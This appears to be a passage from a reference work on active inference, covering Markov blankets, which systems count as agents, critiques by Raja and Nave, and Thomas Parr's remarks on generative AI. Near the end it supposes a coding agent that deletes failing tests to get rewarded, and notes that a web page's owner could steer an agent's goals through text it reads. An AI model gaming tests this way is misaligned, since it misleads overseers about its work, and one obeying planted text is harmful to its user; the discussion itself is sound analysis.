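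The recipe does provide some rival models. Parr and colleagues describe removing parts of expected free energy to produce simpler agents, including ones that only maximise utility, and a researcher can fit these to the same choices. *As One and Many* (2024), published in a journal in 2025, extends fitting beyond individuals by estimating a generative model for a whole group of simulated agents from the group's behaviour. Tests on simulated agents can show whether a fitting method works, but not whether animals choose by expected free energy.

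One useful test would be to train the rat in a different maze to learn that a light marks the food, then put the light above the arm with the food in this one. If the rat had been visiting the cue for information, it would no longer need the cue and should go straight to the food. If it had merely learned that runs go well when they begin at the cue, it would probably keep going there for a while.

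## What counts as an agent, and whether artificial systems qualify

A researcher can fit a model to a rat's choices without deciding what makes the rat an agent. Under the free energy principle, that question starts with the Markov blanket, the boundary that the modeller drew around the rat's nervous system. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket, the formal definition is

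p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

Someone who knows the state of the blanket therefore learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside. Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold or warm, a thermometer shows which with 90% accuracy, and a thermostat's control circuit registers the thermometer's reading with 90% accuracy. An engineer who knows only that the circuit has registered "cold" should put the probability of a cold room at 82%. If she also sees that the thermometer shows "cold", the probability is 90%, whatever the circuit has registered. (This ignores the heater's effect on the room.)

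Markov blankets are common, so having one is little evidence of agency. Acting on the world is a more demanding criterion, and choosing actions by their expected consequences is more demanding still.

### A stone, a thermostat, a bacterium and a rat

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022), which Parr co-wrote, divides the blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not directly influence, and active states, which the outside does not directly influence. It calls a system without active states inert. It adds that no observer could ever tell whether an inert system was minimising free energy, because its internal states would have no observable effect. It gives the interior of a black hole as an example.

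| System | Sensory states | Active states | What determines the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Outermost layer | Layer just beneath it | Flow of heat |
| Thermostat | Thermometer reading | Heater switch | Whether the reading is below the set temperature |
| Bacterium | Receptors on its surface | Flagella | Whether the concentration of food has just risen |
| Rat in a maze | Signals from eyes and whiskers | Signals to muscles | Expected free energy of each policy |

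By this definition, a stone probably isn't inert. Its outermost layer exchanges heat with the air, while the layer beneath exchanges heat only with the outermost layer and the interior. The two layers fit the definitions of sensory and active states. But warming the night air isn't acting in the ordinary sense, so an agent needs more than active states.

A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature, but it only compares the current reading with a fixed number. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on as the room got colder. A bacterium is far more complicated, but a similar rule explains much of how it finds food. It swims straight for longer when the concentration of food is rising, and otherwise soon turns in a random direction. It doesn't need to compare possible futures to do this.

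The rat does compare them, by their expected free energy, if the model of the maze in the previous section is right.

A system can plan without knowing that it is the one acting. In *Path integrals*, Friston and colleagues describe "strange" systems, whose active states do not directly influence their internal states. Such a system learns of its own actions only through its senses, so it has to infer them along with everything else. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) discusses a remark about a fish of this kind, which "just believes this is how the world works". To recognise itself as the agent, the fish would need beliefs about its own beliefs. The paper then measures the sense of agency by how strongly the system believes that its lower-level internal states and its actions are related.

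### From a partition to a description in terms of inference

How does a system with a blanket come to look as though it is making inferences? Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, another paper with Parr as a co-author, start from an equation that physicists use for many kinds of system:

ẋ = f(x) + ω

Here ẋ is the rate at which the system's states change, f(x) is the part of that change that depends on the current state, and ω is random fluctuation. They assume the system keeps returning to a characteristic set of states, so the probability p(x) of finding it in each state stays the same over some timescale. The surprise of a state is −ln p(x).

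Suppose the temperature of an office is normally distributed around 20°C, with a standard deviation of 2°C. The surprise is then 2 higher at 24°C than at 20°C. If the random fluctuations have a variance of 1 per minute, the office at 24°C cools by half a degree a minute on average. One could describe this as the office reducing its surprise, or simply as a warm office cooling down. Larger systems can also cycle through equally probable states, as in breathing and daily rhythms.

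Friston and colleagues next divide the states into external, sensory, active and internal. External states don't directly influence active or internal ones, and internal states don't directly influence external or sensory ones. Under some technical conditions on the circulating part, these missing influences make the internal and external states independent given the blanket, which consists of the sensory and active states.

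The step to inference is partly a matter of definition. Each sensory state has a corresponding most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Friston and colleagues pair the two and treat the internal state as encoding a belief with that distribution. For example, if a thermometer reading of 18°C usually goes with 2 volts in the control circuit and a room temperature of about 18.2°C, then 2 volts encodes the belief that the room is at about 18.2°C.

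This belief is correct by construction, so the divergence term in variational free energy is zero and free energy equals surprise. In the equations, the internal and active states already move towards less surprising states, apart from the circulation. Friston and colleagues can therefore rewrite that movement as minimising free energy, treating changes in internal states as perception and changes in active states as action.

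They also point out that the derivation works just as well with the labels for inside and outside swapped, in which case the room would have beliefs about the thermostat. The straightforward version applies only to systems with more internal states, and more active states, than sensory ones, so a thermostat with one reading and one switch would not qualify.

Friston and colleagues ask whether all this is "just teleological window-dressing". They answer that the equations match those of a Bayesian filter, an algorithm engineers use to track a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The mathematical link is substantial, but it doesn't show that any particular system contains such an algorithm. Friston and colleagues are more cautious in *Path integrals*, posted later the same year. They write that an observer can only say it looks as if the system is inferring, because the internal states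 are hidden behind the blanket.

Two simulations in *Made simpler* illustrate the difference between acting and planning. In one, an arm produces something like handwriting. The agent expects its finger to be drawn to a succession of points, and its arm moves to fulfil the resulting predictions. The agent doesn't compare alternative movements. In the other, the agent sees one part of a face at a time and must work out whether the face is upright, inverted or rotated. It uses expected free energy to choose each of eight eye movements, and becomes steadily more confident of the right answer.

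To derive planning from the same equations, Friston and colleagues consider systems whose own states have almost no random fluctuations. For these "precise particles", the improbability of a course of action equals its expected free energy, so the most likely course is the one with the lowest expected free energy. They suggest that this precision may be part of what separates concierges from candle flames, though planets also move very predictably and nobody thinks they plan. They also mention that systems may differ in how far into the future their models have to extend to account for their behaviour, which seems closer to what people mean by planning.

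The Active Inference Institute devoted the three sessions of livestream 045 to this paper. The Institute's short description of the sessions doesn't cover what the speakers added, but that should be clear from the public transcript and recordings.

### Objections from Raja and Nave

In *The Markov Blanket Trick* (2021), the cognitive scientist Vicente Raja and colleagues object that the free energy principle "is not the general principle it is claimed to be", a line the Active Inference Institute quotes to introduce a podcast about the paper. The "trick" is to extend Bayesian inference to every domain by drawing a Markov blanket around whatever one wants to explain. Raja and colleagues also argue that active inference assumes successful perception and action instead of explaining them.

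The thermostat shows why this objection is serious. Friston and colleagues treated its 2 volts as a belief about the room by pairing internal states with distributions over external ones. They could also have treated the room's state as a belief about the thermostat. If the description fits both, it can't be evidence that either one makes inferences.

Friston and colleagues accept much of this in *Made simpler*, though they don't present it as a reply to Raja. They call the principle almost tautological and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which nobody expects to explain how to throw a ball. The principle is mathematics and can't be falsified, but a specific generative model of a specific animal can be. Each model must therefore be judged on its own evidence, and the principle gains little support when one of them fits. The comparison with physics is also disputed.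 A paper by Radomski and Dołęga discusses the gaps between the two principles, and Parr and colleagues included it in the collection that their 2025 editorial introduces.

Friston and others published commentaries on Raja's paper. Raja debated it with the computational neuroscientist Jeff Beck and the host Darius Parvizi-Wayne in the 15 February 2024 episode of the Institute's podcast, Active Inference Insights. The episode's description does not include Beck's answers.

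The philosopher Kathryn Nave objects that the framework misses what is distinctive of living things. According to New Books Network's summary of *A Drive to Survive* (2025), she argues that organisms are inherently unstable and continually produce themselves through metabolism, while the free energy principle belongs to a tradition that explains purposive behaviour as keeping a system stable. Her alternative is constraint closure, as she explained on the podcast Brain Inspired. A bacterium's membrane, for example, holds together the chemicals whose reactions rebuild the membrane. A thermostat's casing does not depend on the thermostat's work in any such way. It can sit in a drawer for ten years and still switch on a heater, while most bacteria would have fallen apart. (Bacterial spores, which can lie dormant for years, are an awkward case.)

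*Path integrals* offers a partial reply. Friston and colleagues work with probabilities of paths through time, so they no longer have to assume that a system settles into a steady state. The mathematics can therefore apply to an organism that grows, ages and changes its habits. But the derivation still starts from a partition into inside, outside and blanket, and it doesn't explain how a cell builds and repairs its own boundary. Nave's objection therefore seems stronger against the principle as an account of life than against active inference as a way to model choices. A rat's metabolism affects its behaviour, but a researcher can often predict which arm of a maze the rat will enter without modelling its metabolism.

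### What Parr has said about artificial systems

The Institute's descriptions of its sessions don't show whether Parr has discussed artificial systems there. He has given two long podcast interviews elsewhere on related subjects. The description of the Machine Learning Street Talk episode *Dr. Thomas Parr* (1 May 2024) lists agency and consciousness among the topics that active inference helps to explore, but doesn't attribute a position on AI to him.

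UX Magazine's *How do human brains inform “thinking” machines, with Dr. Thomas Parr* (2024) was more directly about AI. It is an hour-long episode of the podcast Invisible Machines, released on 20 December. Josh Tyson, one of the hosts, wrote that the conversation explored how active inference could influence AI development, particularly the design of conversational systems. He also asked whether the principles that guide human behaviour could shape "thinking" machines. These are Tyson's words, and they don't show how Parr answered.

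The editorial *Five Fristonian Formulae*, published on 10 September 2025, is better evidence because Parr is its first author. Parr and colleagues credit Friston with advancing the understanding of brains and "possibly, how we might build artificial brains". They write that systems that plan by expected free energy appear to have purpose "and, perhaps, sentience". They also point to work in the same collection on physical robots, the design of artificial embodied systems, and whether it is feasible to emulate an individual person's brain. These are brief, hedged comments by six people, two of whom worked for companies at the time (Rosalyn Moran at Stanhope AI and Maxwell Ramstead at Noumenal Labs).

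Carleton University's abstract for Parr's talk on 11 March 2026 covers perception, action, neuroanatomy and neurological disease, but does not mention AI. The editorial and the descriptions of the talk and interviews include no views from Parr on AI risk or governance.

### Passive models and agents that act

Parr's most substantial published argument about AI is in *Generating meaning* (2024), which he wrote with Giovanni Pezzulo, Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Friston. They argued that brains and generative AI both use generative models but learn them in very different ways. An organism has to control its interactions with the world to stay alive, so its model must capture how its actions will change its sensations. The paper describes the models that generative AI systems learn as passive. An organism constantly tests its best models by acting, and Pezzulo and colleagues considered this testing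 essential for genuine understanding.

The office worker from the start of this reference illustrates the value of acting. In her records, it is raining 80% of the time when her colleague carries an umbrella. If she hands him one herself, the probability of rain stays at 50%. She can't learn from these records alone that umbrellas don't cause rain, but she can learn it from this experiment. A passive learner can sometimes learn about causes too, because the written record includes other people's experiments.

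The paper's highlights, which MindBlog reposted in February 2024, describe language models as good at generating text and images. As of December 2026, AI agents also browse the web, buy things, and write and run software. An agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and changes the code is testing its expectations by acting. Developers also train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system's own actions affect what it learns from. The claim that generative AI learns only passively is therefore out of date, although most systems still begin by learning from large amounts of recorded text.

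A narrower version of the claim is true. An animal's brain keeps changing as the animal acts, whereas a deployed AI agent's underlying network usually stays fixed during a task. The agent often loses what it discovered once the task ends, unless it saves notes or its developer uses the session for later training.

The point about survival also holds. If a shopping agent orders the wrong printer, its user bears the cost, and the agent runs just as well the next day. But this complicates the argument about understanding. If understanding depends on testing a model by acting, current agents already have some of what it requires. If it depends on having a life to sustain, acting is not enough, and Pezzulo and colleagues need a separate reason why survival matters. Researchers could test the claim about acting by training one agent on its own actions and another only on recordings of them, then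 giving both tasks in which familiar correlations no longer hold, but a similar test of survival is harder to imagine.

Whether these systems count as agents also depends on what "active inference" means. The online essay *The two conceptions of Active Inference* distinguishes active inference as a design for intelligent systems from active inference as a theory of agency. Language-model agents do not generally follow the design, but the theory might still describe them.

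To apply it, someone would first have to decide where to draw the Markov blanket. For a single running agent, incoming text and images could be the sensory states, and messages and commands to other software could be the active states. But the same network may be running thousands of other tasks, so the blanket could go around one session or the whole service. Either way, the system acts on the world in a much stronger sense than a stone does.

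Showing that an agent chooses actions by their expected consequences is harder. A written plan is weak evidence, because the agent might have produced it without using it. A better test would change what one option leads to, for example by adding a large return fee at one shop, and check whether the agent's choice changes in situations unlike those in its training. An agent that passed a wide range of such tests would have a good claim to be grouped with the rat in the table. It still wouldn't meet Nave's standard, because it doesn't produce or repair itself.

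### Who sets an artificial agent's preferences

*The Problem of Meaning* (2022) suggests that the imperative to minimise expected free energy could give an artificial agent a norm of its own, so that information would mean something to the agent and not just to its users. It also considers the objection that such an agent would only be a model of autonomy, and that real autonomy might require a material body.

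A simpler problem with the proposal is that telling an agent to minimise expected free energy doesn't determine what it will seek, because expected free energy includes the agent's prior preferences. In an agent built by the textbook's recipe, the modeller usually writes those preferences into the C array. The agent can be curious without anyone specifying preferences, but what it is curious about still depends on the model that somebody built or trained.

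A language-model agent usually has no C array specifying its preferences. Its developer influences them through training, and its user through instructions. In *Path integrals*, Friston and colleagues interpret a system's most likely paths as its preferred ones. On that reading, an agent's preferences are whatever it characteristically brings about, which may differ from what its developer intended. For example, if a developer rewards a coding agent for passing tests and it learns to delete the tests it fails, then it prefers passing tests to writing working code.

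Someone modelling such an agent could treat a user's request as an observation. The agent would already have a preference for doing what the user wants, and would use the request to infer what that is. Alternatively, the modeller could treat the request as a change to the agent's preferences. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent, including the owner of a web page it visits, could then help set its goals.
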